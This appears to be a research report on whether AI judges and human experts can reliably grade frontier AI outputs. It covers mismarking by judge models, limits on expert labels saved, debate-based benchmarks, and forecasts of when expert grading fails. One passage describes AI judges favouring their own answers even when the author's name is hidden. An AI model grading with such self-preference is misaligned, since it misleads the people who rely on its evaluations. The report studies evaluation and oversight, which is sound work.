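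### When the judge is weaker than the model

Omni-MATH is a set of 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems. Its makers trained a small model, Omni-Judge, to compare a model's final answer with the answer key. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) cleaned up the problems and set aside 247 that this kind of judge couldn't mark fairly, such as requests for a proof. They then had Omni-Judge and a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, mark five models' answers to the other 4,181.

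| Model | Score from Omni-Judge | Score from GPT-5 mini | Difference, easiest quarter | Difference, hardest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% | −3.3 | −12.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% | −1.5 | +3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% | −2.3 | +2.3 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% | −3.1 | −9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% | −2.5 | −6.7 |

The differences are Omni-Judge's score minus GPT-5 mini's, in percentage points. They grew steadily with difficulty for Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude, but not for the other two models. Changing the judge also moved Gemini 3 Pro from third place to first.

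The judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians checked 100 of these. In 14 cases the problem or its answer key was faulty. Excluding those, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the disagreements, usually because it misjudged whether two expressions were equal. For example, it rejected (3 + √93)/6 because the answer was written as 1/2 + √93/6 in the key.

The 96.4% is a share of the disagreements, not of all Omni-Judge's verdicts. If the sample is typical, Omni-Judge mismarked roughly 270 of GPT-5's 4,181 answers, or 6.5%, plus any on which both judges made the same mistake. The scores imply that it rejected about 190 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted and accepted about 150 that GPT-5 mini rejected. Omni-Judge's errors nearly cancelled out in GPT-5's score but lowered Gemini 3 Pro's by 6.5 points.

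GPT-5 mini made grading mistakes too. One answer key listed only four pairs of whole numbers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². GPT-5 gave an infinite family of pairs, including 9 and 2, which work because 17 divides 85. GPT-5 mini had instructions to trust the key, so it marked the complete answer wrong. Among the problems that Ballon and colleagues had set aside, 28 lacked a necessary picture or table. GPT-5 correctly replied that it didn't have enough information, but GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong.

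*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that small judges trained for grading have become popular because they can outperform larger general-purpose models and resist common biases. Omni-Judge's record suggests that evaluators need to retest such judges whenever the models being graded improve.

### Marking proofs

Proofs are harder to mark because the judge has to follow the whole argument. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors, each meant to lower the score by a certain number of points on the olympiad's scale of 0 to 7. Most were logical gaps, and the others included misapplied theorems, misreadings of the problem, calculation errors and incomplete justifications.

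Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions. Their grades differed by at most one point on 85% of the solutions, and their quadratic weighted kappa was 0.76. This version of Cohen's kappa weights disagreements by the square of their size, so a four-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-point one.

None of the 14 models tested reached 0.70, a common minimum for automated scoring in education, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without them, the best model reached 0.53. Models often graded too generously. In one set of results, Gemini 3 Pro's grades were too high by 1.35 points on average and Kimi K2.5's by 2.24, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's were too low by 0.69.

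Taking the most common of 16 grades from the same model helped only slightly. Ospanov and colleagues had set the models to vary little between attempts, so the 16 grades were far from independent. A more elaborate method worked better for some models. The model argues for each possible grade, then scores how fair each argument is and devotes more attempts to the most promising grades. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa from 0.45 to 0.63 but DeepSeek's only from 0.64 to 0.66. The method also requires a reference solution, which nobody has for a new theorem.

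The four models in that comparison are weaker than today's best, and planted errors may differ from natural ones. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, used real errors that referees had found in First Proof's second batch of AI-written solutions. They dropped one system's solutions because they had so many errors, and kept only those on which the referees agreed. That left 3 correct proofs and 13 flawed ones, with 24 errors in total. For example, one proof defined a technical object incorrectly, and another asserted a crucial relation without any calculation.

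OpenAI's GPT-5.5 read each proof and listed its faults. It found 54% of the errors that referees had found, and 76% of the faults it listed matched one of those errors. Barkallah and colleagues then had the model rewrite each proof as short modules, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument, and check them one at a time. This can expose a step that treats an earlier result as stronger than it is. GPT-5.5 then found 66% of the errors, and 77% of the faults it listed were correct. Repeating the checks raised the share of errors it found to 71%.

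The improvement from 54% to 66% amounts to about three errors, so it could be luck. Three correct proofs are also too few to show how often GPT-5.5 would reject sound work. And GPT-5.5 was tested against a list of errors that it had helped to prepare by merging the referees' reports, and it also decided which complaints matched the list.

In larger tests, an AI critic found a smaller share of the errors when the material was harder. With eight attempts at each proof, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini found about 90% of the errors in competition proofs. In 100 research papers, it found roughly 60% of 109 errors that the papers' authors had later acknowledged. It also reported several other faults per paper, some of which may have been real.

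A critic that finds two-thirds of the errors can help a referee, but it would pass a third of the proofs that contain a single error. A model that is good at solving problems may still be bad at grading solutions. Barkallah and colleagues cite a finding that Google's Gemini Deep Think, which performed at gold-medal level in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, was only 50% accurate at grading olympiad proofs.

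### How much expert work can a judge save?

Evaluators can correct a biased judge if experts mark a sample of the same answers:

corrected score = judge's pass rate on all answers + (experts' pass rate on the sample − judge's pass rate on the sample)

This removes the bias on average, but the result is only as precise as the sample allows. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out how many expert labels a judge can save when experts and judge both give pass-or-fail verdicts. They considered every correction method that is right on average and treats the questions as a random sample. Even with unlimited free verdicts from the judge:

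largest possible share of labels saved = ρ²

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. Dorner and colleagues proved that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time but no more often than the model answers correctly. Such a judge therefore reduces the number of expert labels needed by at most half.

Such a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model, so its own errors obscure the model's errors, which it is supposed to count. Suppose a model gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones. This table applies the formula to three possible judges.

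| Judge | Right answers passed | Wrong answers failed | Most labels it can save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate on both kinds | 810 of 900 | 90 of 100 | 39% |
| 90% accurate overall, catches every wrong answer | 800 of 900 | 100 of 100 | 44% |
| 99% accurate on both kinds | 891 of 900 | 99 of 100 | 90% |

The judge that is 90% accurate on both right and wrong answers fails 180 answers, and half of them are right. If evaluators needed 1,000 expert labels without a judge, they would need about 610 with this one and about 100 with the 99% accurate judge.

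Dorner and colleagues also measured the possible savings on a test of general knowledge and a test of chat responses. Judges exceeded the limit of one half only when leading models of the time graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model, and the savings were often far below half.

High agreement between a judge and experts doesn't guarantee accurate scores. A judge that agrees with experts 96.2% of the time, as the one in *MKA* did, could still score a model up to 3.8 points too high or too low. If it scored one model too high and another too low, it could hide a true gap of up to 7.6 points, and leading models often differ by less than that.

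The limit of one half does not apply when marking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when evaluators have enough data to train a specialist judge. It also applies to human judges, so crowd workers who are less accurate than a model can save little expert work in marking the model's answers.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates a model's score by accounting for how often the judge passes correct answers and how often it passes wrong ones. If evaluators already knew those rates, they might need fewer new expert labels. But rates measured on an older model may not apply to a newer one whose mistakes are more convincing.

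### Self-preference and shared mistakes

AI judges tend to rate their own answers above other models' answers. Dorner and colleagues cite several studies of this bias, and others that found judges prefer longer answers and lists regardless of quality. Ospanov and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to plant errors in a second set of proofs, and did not then test it as a grader because it might favour its own work. Hiding the author's name may not prevent this favouritism, since a model can recognise its own style. Evaluators can use a judge from another company, but it may have learned the same mistakes from the same textbooks and websites.

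Shared mistakes also limit what a panel of judges can do. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are wrong and each judge catches 80% of the errors. One judge then misses errors in 2% of all answers, and two judges whose misses are independent both miss errors in 0.4%. But if half of the model's errors come from a misconception that every judge shares, at least 5% of its answers are undetected errors no matter how many judges there are.

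In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can grade answers to questions they find hard themselves. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. For each one, they paired a right answer with a wrong one, which made 350 pairs in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Each judge saw every pair twice, in opposite orders, and got no credit if its choices contradicted each other. Since GPT-4o had written both answers, judges couldn't rely on differences between models' styles.

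Many strong models of the time, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than random guessing. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the pairs may be unusually hard for GPT-4o because they come from its mistakes. Newer models would probably do far better on these pairs, but they could have the same problem with questions at the limit of their own ability.

### Letting models attack each other's answers

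Marro and colleagues, who coined the term "post-comprehension regime" for a time when current benchmark methods stop working, propose a test that has no trusted answer key. Their Critique-Resilient Benchmarking works like this:

1. Model A writes a question and its own answer.
2. Model B can challenge A's answer or argue that the question has a defect. If the challenge succeeds, the question is discarded.
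3. B answers the question. If it can't, A wins.
4. A either accepts B's answer, in which case B wins, or alleges a specific error and gives evidence such as a counterexample.
5. A and B may debate the allegation, and then other models vote on it. If they disagree, a person rules on the alleged error. B wins if the allegation fails.

An answer counts as correct if nobody proves a specific error in it. The models are then ranked with a formula similar to the one behind chess ratings:

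probability that B wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(b − a − d))

Here *b* is B's strength at answering, *a* is A's strength at setting questions that others fail, and *d* is how much harder this question is than A's average question. If *b* equals *a* + *d*, B has a 50% chance of winning. If *b* is one unit higher, the chance is 73%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results, with a penalty on extreme values, so no person has to label questions as easy or hard.

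Marro and colleagues ran the test on eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, and the other seven tried to answer it, producing 2,464 question-answer pairs. Removing faulty questions left 1,897 pairs. The answering model won 1,226 of these and the questioner won 671.

The rankings were plausible, with DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro at the top and GPT-3.5 last. Their rank correlations with results from three mathematics competitions were between 0.82 and 0.85. However, the eight models ranged so widely in ability that this was a fairly easy test of a ranking method, and passing it is only weak evidence that the method can separate the top four.

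People ruled on only 44 alleged errors in answers, plus 17 claims about the questions or the questioners' own answers. Including earlier trials, they ruled on 186 claims in about 90 person-hours, or roughly half an hour per claim. First Proof's referees spent about 12 hours on each solution, although the problems were much harder.

Replacing the human rulings with those of any one model, even GPT-3.5, hardly changed the rankings. That supports the idea that ruling on a specific error is easier than finding it. Some disputes were very easy, though. In one, a model had confused two ways of measuring the size of a mathematical operator and conceded the mistake during the debate. GPT-3.5 still voted for that model, even though it explained that the criticism was valid.

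An answer can be wrong even if the critic doesn't challenge it. Of the models' 1,819 answers, 1,201 (66%) counted as correct because the model that had set the question raised no objection, and no other model or person checked them. If both models relied on the same false theorem, the wrong answer would pass. A weaker critic may also miss errors that a stronger one would catch, so the verdict might depend on which model is the critic. People also never saw the 566 allegations that the voting models upheld unanimously.

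Experts could measure the first problem by fully checking a random sample of accepted answers. If they found no errors in 50 answers, the true error rate would probably be below about 6%. The method also works only where a wrong answer contains an error that someone can point to and check. It suits mathematics and code better than business strategy, where a bad plan may contain no false statement.

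### Looking for contradictions

Another way to find errors without an answer key is to ask a model related questions and check that its answers are consistent. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They found a chess engine that gave opposite evaluations to equivalent positions. In their legal test, a model denied a defendant bail, then granted it when the researchers added a serious crime to the defendant's record.

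If a model's answers contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody knows the right answer. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a drug trial will succeed and, when asked separately, a 50% chance that it will fail. The two should add up to 100%, but they add up to 120%. Whatever the true chance is, the two errors total at least 20 percentage points, so at least one forecast is off by 10 points or more.

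Evaluators can test AI judges in the same way, as Tan and colleagues did when they reversed the order of each pair of answers. Evaluators could also submit one answer in two equivalent forms, such as (3 + √93)/6 and 1/2 + √93/6, and count how often the marks differ. This might have exposed Omni-Judge's main weakness without any mathematician checking its verdicts.

The number of contradictions doesn't give a model's error rate, because a model can be consistently wrong. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer answer will make the same choice when the order of the answers is reversed. Consistency checks can therefore rule out a bad judge, but passing them doesn't show that a judge is good. A good result also means less if developers train models to pass that particular check.

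### Judging research proposals

Research proposals are harder to check than proofs, because a weak proposal may contain no errors. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experts. The best model matched experts' preferences 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. With only 92 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the model's score runs from about 50% to 70%, so it may have done little better than chance.

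Newer models have not improved on this. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 and found that two newer models scored near chance (50%) and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With so few pairs, a score slightly below 50% could easily be bad luck, but a score far below it would mean that the model was responding to something real in the proposals and consistently choosing the ones the experts rejected.

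The human estimate of 77% shows that experts often disagree, so some of the test's labels may reflect one group's preferences. Carrying out both proposals in some pairs would give a better standard, but it could take months and cost far more than asking an expert to choose.

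## How can the end of reliable human grading be forecast?

Evaluators still need experts to check AI judges and to settle disputes that models can't. Forecasting how long those experts will remain reliable requires a precisely defined event, early signs of it, and a trend to extrapolate. The best-known trend is for software. On one set of assumptions, a panel with 40 hours per item will no longer have enough time to check the hardest useful tasks at some point between July 2027 and January 2028. Other reasonable assumptions move that date by more than a year.

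### Writing a question that can resolve

"When will AI be too advanced for humans to grade?" can't be answered, because two people could see the same evidence and disagree about whether it had happened. Most people already can't grade a research proof, while a specialist with ten years to spare could grade almost anything. A usable question has to specify the field, the type of output, the graders' qualifications, the hours they may spend, the accuracy they must reach and the date. A version for software might read:

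> By 31 December 2028, will panels of three software engineers, each with at least five years' experience, fail to grade a leading AI model's programs reliably? Each panel may spend up to 40 hours in total on a program and may not use AI. The organisers use tests that the engineers never see to choose 100 faulty and 100 sound programs. The panels fail if the share of faulty programs they reject is less than 50 percentage points above the share of sound programs they reject. The question is void if nobody completes such a trial.

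The 50-point threshold is based on how grading errors affect comparisons between models. If panels reject 70% of faulty programs and 20% of sound ones, a true 10-point gap between two models appears as 5 points, and evaluators need about four times as many programs to detect it. An organisation that could afford more grading might choose a lower threshold.

Without the last sentence, a forecaster who thought nobody would pay for the test would answer "no" whatever they believed about the engineers. Cost is a real obstacle: if every panel used its full 40 hours, the test would take 8,000 hours and cost $800,000 at $100 an hour. The result would still have a margin of error of about 12 points, so panels whose true figure was 45 points would score above 50, and pass, about one time in five.

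"Leading" also needs a definition, such as ranking in the top three on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. A second question that allows AI tools would be useful, because engineers with a good AI critic might pass this test long after unaided engineers fail it.

### Which signs come early

| Indicator | When it changes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
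| Cost per useful question | Early | Questions can become hard to write while answers stay easy to check |
| Hours per verdict | Early | It can't rise if the organisers fix the hours |
| Share of seeded errors caught | As grading fails | Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones |
| Agreement between graders | Unpredictable | Graders who share a mistake agree more |
| Share of disputes later settled in the model's favour | Late | It covers only verdicts that somebody challenges |

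The time graders spend on each verdict should rise before their accuracy falls, because they can take longer over harder work until they run out of time. First Proof's figures provide little evidence on this, because both of its grading meetings lasted a fixed two days. An organiser who wants an early warning has to let some graders take as long as they like.

The share of seeded errors that graders catch directly measures how reliable their grading is, and evaluators can also use it to forecast when grading will stop being reliable. Suppose engineers catch 80% of the errors in a program when they have 40 hours and 60% when they have 20. If programs then double in length and take twice as long to check, 40 hours will allow only as much scrutiny as 20 hours does today, so the catch rate should fall to about 60%. Testing graders with half the hours therefore estimates what they will catch with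 the full hours once programs have doubled in length, provided that longer programs are no harder to check per hour of work.

Disputes over grades are the most persuasive evidence, but also the slowest to arrive. For example, the physics audit by Yale and Jump found that most of the errors marked against the model were not model errors, but by then the faulty benchmarks were in use.

Agreement is the weakest of the five because it can rise or fall as grading gets worse, so a forecaster should read it only alongside the share of errors graders catch.

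### A forecast based on labour

A labour-based forecast compares the time experts need to check a task with the time they have. Its main input is a model's time horizon, which METR measures mostly on software jobs that a program can score. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how the group's earlier set of 228 tasks worked. Engineers typically made about four timed attempts at each task, and METR averaged the successful times to get the task's length. Each model then tried the task repeatedly, and METR fitted a curve to the results:

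log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here *p* is the model's chance of completing a task of length *t*, α is higher for more capable models, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, the task length at which *p* is 50%, equals 2^(α/β).

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Evaluators learn most from tasks that a model sometimes fails. As horizons grow, those tasks get longer and take more time to check.

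If checking a task takes a fixed share of the time needed to do it, then:

months until the limit = doubling time × log₂(hours available / (checking share × time horizon))

Suppose checking a task takes 10% as long as doing it, and a panel has 40 hours per item. A 27-hour task then takes 2.7 hours to check, and the panel reaches its limit after 3.6 × log₂(40/2.7), or about 14 months, in January 2028. If checking takes 30% as long, the same task takes 8.1 hours to check, and the panel reaches its limit after about 8 months, in the summer of 2027.

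The 40 hours and both checking shares are assumptions. In GDPval, a first review took a measured 27% or so of the time needed to do the task, which is close to the higher share. But those were office tasks averaging less than seven hours, and the share could be quite different for a program that takes months to write. The higher share also fits a panel of three people who each read the whole program at 10% of the original effort, for a total of 30%.

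Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption changed | Months, if checking takes 10% | Months, if checking takes 30% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 8 |
| Panel has 80 hours per item | 18 | 12 |
| True horizon is 2.3 times as long | 10 | 4 |
| True horizon is 2.3 times shorter | 18 | 13 |
| Horizon doubles every 7 months | 27 | 16 |
| Horizon is 3 hours | 25 | 20 |

The factor of 2.3 comes from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger. Horizons would move by that factor if METR's human times were off by as much as one engineer typically differs from another, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger engineers had attempted the harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time as well.

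Adding grading hours delays the limit surprisingly little, by 3.6 months for each doubling. If checking an item takes 10% as long as doing the task, a panel would need nearly 2,800 hours per item to keep up for three years, which is well over a year of one person's work. A tool that cut checking time from 30% to 10% of doing time would delay the limit by less than six months.

Panels could still grade some software beyond this limit. They could check shorter tasks, but strong models would rarely fail them, so evaluators would need many more tasks to tell two models apart. Panels could also check parts of a long program, at the risk of missing faults elsewhere.

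### Why the software trend may not carry over

The fields with the fastest measured progress are often those that need human graders least. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check many answers. Developers can use those checks to train models as well as test them. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up similarly on work that is harder to check.

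Models also do worse on the messier tasks that people give them at work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how coding agents were changing the company's research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a trained model. The 46% completion rate suggests a time horizon of roughly three hours for the research tasks, which the last row of the table uses. That row keeps the 3.6-month doubling time, although horizons on internal work may grow more slowly.

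Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that they do. Naam compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's trend and Epoch AI's index. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If internal horizons doubled at METR's pace, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 18 months. But Naam found that from June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. If that continued, the delay would keep growing. The factor of 33 doesn't apply directly to the forecast above, which uses measured horizons at 50% success rather than extrapolated horizons at 80%.

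METR has also started to test judgement. In one new task, models designed AI evaluations for METR to use, and its staff scored the designs. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the staff found none good enough to use, although they rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 as borderline. A year earlier, they had rated every model clearly below the standard. There are too few of these tasks to give a reliable trend, but they show that METR's staff still confidently grade work that has no answer key.

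The forecast also extends far beyond the tasks anyone has timed. A panel reaches its limit when the horizon is 133 hours at the 30% share, or 400 hours at the 10% share. In January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the rest. Difficulty may not rise steadily with task length. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30, while difficulty rose in a nearly straight line outside that range. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but nobody has the data to tell whether difficulty levels off again, or rises steeply, between 27 and 400 hours.

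Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, suggests that many projects lasting months are really collections of tasks lasting a few weeks. If so, a model that can reliably do those tasks might soon manage the whole project. Graders could divide up the checking in the same way and reach a verdict sooner, but they would spend as many hours in total, and someone would still have to check that the pieces fit together.

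Progress could also speed up. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's overall progress is already at least twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. If each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the last, the 14-month forecast would fall to 12 months.

### A forecast based on accuracy

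Time is not the only limit, because graders can also make more mistakes than the model they are grading. An accuracy-based forecast estimates when the model's error rate will fall below the panel's:

months until the crossing = halving time × log₂(model's error rate / panel's error rate)

The halving time is how long the model's error rate takes to fall by half. Suppose a model is wrong on 20% of tasks today and each grader gives the wrong verdict on 10% of outputs. A majority vote of three graders is wrong 2.8% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 10% of the time, the same as a single grader, if they all make the same mistakes.

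| Model's error rate halves every | Months, if graders share all their mistakes | Months, if their mistakes are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 9 |
| 6 months | 6 | 17 |
| 12 months | 12 | 34 |

All these inputs are assumptions, although the fastest halving time has a precedent. On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's best error rate fell from about 23% with o1 to 12% with o3 three months later. Two models from one company are weak evidence of a trend, and errors in the answer key make halving times look longer as scores approach the ceiling.

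The panel's error rate is just as uncertain, and the forecast needs to take it from a seeded test with the same graders and the same hours. Experts' own test scores are a poor substitute because they measure how well experts answer questions, not how well they judge answers. On GPQA Diamond, using those scores would have put the crossing in 2024, when OpenAI's models passed both groups of experts.

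When the model's error rate falls to the panel's, half of the outputs the panel rejects are right, provided the panel errs equally often on right and wrong outputs. For example, if the model and the panel are both wrong 10% of the time, then in 1,000 outputs the panel correctly rejects 90 of the 100 wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 90 of the 900 right ones. Evaluators can look for this point by checking a random sample of rejected outputs, by experiment or some other independent method, to see whether half are right.

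A panel's verdicts become less informative, but still useful, once a model's error rate falls below the panel's. Suppose the panel misgrades 10% of outputs, while one model's true error rate is 5% and another's is 2.5%. The panel would reject 14% of the first model's outputs and 12% of the second's, so the better model would still score better on average. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, evaluators would need about 4,400 outputs from each model, compared with about 900 if the grading were perfect. At 2.7 hours per output, grading 4,400 outputs would take nearly 12,000 hours for each model. Many evaluators would therefore run out of money before the verdicts became useless.

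The comparison fails sooner if the better model's mistakes are harder to spot. But the panel's error rate can also fall. In the *DeepFact* trial, students who reviewed the work of AI fact-checkers cut their error rate from 39% to 9%. A reduction that large would offset about two halvings of a model's error rate.

### What existing forecasts cover

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab made the closest thing to a published forecast of when AI outputs will outrun experts' ability to grade them. It used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models and benchmarks on one scale of difficulty, and added groups of people as though they were models. In its 2026 mapping, domain experts scored 2.54, the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A committee of domain experts scored 2.97, slightly above GPT-5's 2.81, and top performers scored 4.53. The lab extended the trend for the leading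 models in a straight line and forecast that they would reach the top performers' score by October 2027, with a 95% range from May 2027 to March 2028.

That range is too narrow for the data behind it. Most of the human groups had only two to four scores. The lab lists two for technical top performers, both 90%. One came from a leading player of GeoBench, a test of identifying where photographs were taken, and the other from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. One of the committee's scores, 79.6% on a finance benchmark, is the rate at which experts agreed with one another, so it measures consistency instead of ability. The lab also excluded 8 of 38 benchmarks because they are easy for people and hard for AI. With those included, the average person scored higher than the domain experts.

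The lab acknowledges most of these limits and is working on a version with several scales. Even a perfect version would measure how well people solve problems, not how well they grade. In Hong's tests, for example, Epoch AI could still find fault with both models that led its index.

Forecasts of time horizons have been volatile. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In March Cotra, who had by then joined METR, called the January forecast much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. The 27 hours reported in November are much closer to the January forecast, but METR had switched to harder tasks by then, so the comparison doesn't show which forecast was better.

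*METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 analysis, estimated growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Tenfold a year means doubling every 3.6 months, so the slowdown had not appeared in METR's figures by November.

All of these forecasts are about what models can do. A public forecasting platform could host the software question above, ideally with questions on the early indicators. Those questions would resolve within months, and the results would show which forecasters to trust.

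### Errors in the data

METR's longest tasks matter most for a forecast, but they are also the scarcest. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long. The 95% range for the horizon was 8.5 to 55 hours, a gap that models take nearly ten months to cover at the current pace. By June 2026, METR (2026) could not set an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities even with 38 of its hardest software tasks.

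Replacing tasks that have become too easy can also change the trend. METR's original data showed horizons doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and METR has said that this trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. Forecasters can reduce this effect by running several models on both the old and new tasks and using only those shared results to join the two series. This works best if they do it before the old tasks become too easy.

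A forecaster can also mistake better audits for worse experts. Reported errors in FrontierMath rose from about 5% of problems in November 2024 to 42% in June 2026, doubling roughly every six months. The rise came mostly from better checking, so it would be absurd to extend the trend and predict an error rate of 84% by the end of 2026. Forecasters can check for this by keeping a fixed sample of old questions and auditing it again whenever the method changes. If a new method finds three times as many errors in the old sample, a threefold higher error rate in a newer benchmark is no evidence that its writers were less careful.

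### Resolving the forecast without trusting the graders

The hardest problem is deciding whether reliable human grading has ended. If experts can no longer tell good work from bad, having similar experts check their grades won't help, because they may confirm one another's mistakes and report that grading is still reliable.

One solution is to seal the answers in advance. Before grading begins, the organisers decide which outputs are right and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the list. They release the list only after the experts have submitted their verdicts. For software, the organisers can use hidden tests to determine which outputs are right. For medical statistics, they could build a known answer into the data by generating artificial patient records in which a drug cuts deaths by exactly 20%. Models would then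 estimate the effect, and epidemiologists would judge the models' reports.

Sealed answers have to come from problems that somebody already understands, so artificial patients won't reveal anything that medicine has yet to discover. Strong models may also detect that the data are artificial. Organisers should keep the sealed answers away from the company whose model they are testing and from anyone with a stake in the forecast.

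The alternative is to check experts' grades later, once the correct answer is known. Experts could judge research plans now and compare their verdicts with the results after other people have run the experiments, or judge a written proof and then see whether it still holds when translated into Lean. These tests use real work, but they are slow. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow tenfold in a year, so a test that takes a year will show how well experts graded models that are long out of date.

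Delayed results are therefore more useful for checking the quicker tests than for resolving the forecast. Organisers could ask the same experts to find planted errors and to predict which real research plans will succeed. If the experts who caught the most errors also picked the successful plans most reliably, evaluators would have some reason to trust a monthly planted-error test as a warning. If the two results were unrelated, evaluators would need to base the forecast on a different test.

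## Which fields lose reliable human grading first?

Experts will probably lose the ability to grade research judgement first, meaning decisions about which research is worth doing. Long programs, and long proofs written only in prose, are likely to follow. Mathematics written in Lean should stay gradable longest. The order of the other fields is uncertain, because nobody has tested how well experts in several fields find comparable planted errors when given equal time.

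Five properties explain most of the differences between fields. A mechanical check that is easy to run, such as a set of software tests, saves experts from judging every output. When outcomes are known quickly, people soon discover which verdicts were wrong. Agreement among experts shows whether they share a standard. The number of qualified judges limits how much output they can read, and the growth of AI output determines how soon they fall behind.

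| Field | Cheap mechanical check | Time for reality to settle it | How far experts agree | Who can judge | Growth of AI output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes, for proofs in Lean | Years for a prose proof | 92% on AI-written proofs | A few specialists per topic | Fast (372 results in one release) |
| Theoretical physics | Sometimes, by algebra or simulation | Years to decades | 71% on what caused a failed answer | A few specialists per topic | Probably fast |
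| Software | Yes, for whatever the tests cover | Seconds for a crash, years for bad design | Maintainers accepted 68% of changes already in use | Many programmers, few maintainers per project | Very fast (215 possible security flaws a day) |
| Medicine | Rarely | Days to years | 77.5% on rubric items | Many doctors, few subspecialists | Fast for advice |
| Laboratory biology | Lab tests, for narrow claims | Weeks for binding, often years for function | Little data | Few per organism or method | Fast for ideas, slow for experiments |
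| Professional work | For sums and citations | Months to years, mixed with luck | 71% on which output is better | Many | Fast |
| Research judgement | No | Months to years | 77% on which proposal is better | Few | Unknown |

The agreement figures come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the fields. Entries in the last column without a number are rough judgements.

### Software

Automated tests can grade a short programming task in seconds, but they can't show whether a project's maintainers would accept the code. METR (2026) asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes to three projects in SWE-bench Verified, without saying who or what had written them. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for noise in their decisions. Some of the rejected code was merely untidy, but some broke other features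 or didn't fix the problem.

To measure the noise, METR included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. The adjusted rates averaged 24 percentage points below the models' test scores. With a sample of 47, the true acceptance rate for human-written changes could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and the gap from about 16 to 30 points.

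The human-written changes averaged about 17 lines, and the maintainers rated them 90% of the way to acceptable on average, so much of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches. The study gave the models only one attempt, and its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. After an earlier, smaller review by its own staff, METR (2025) warned that automatic scoring may overstate how well AI agents do real work.

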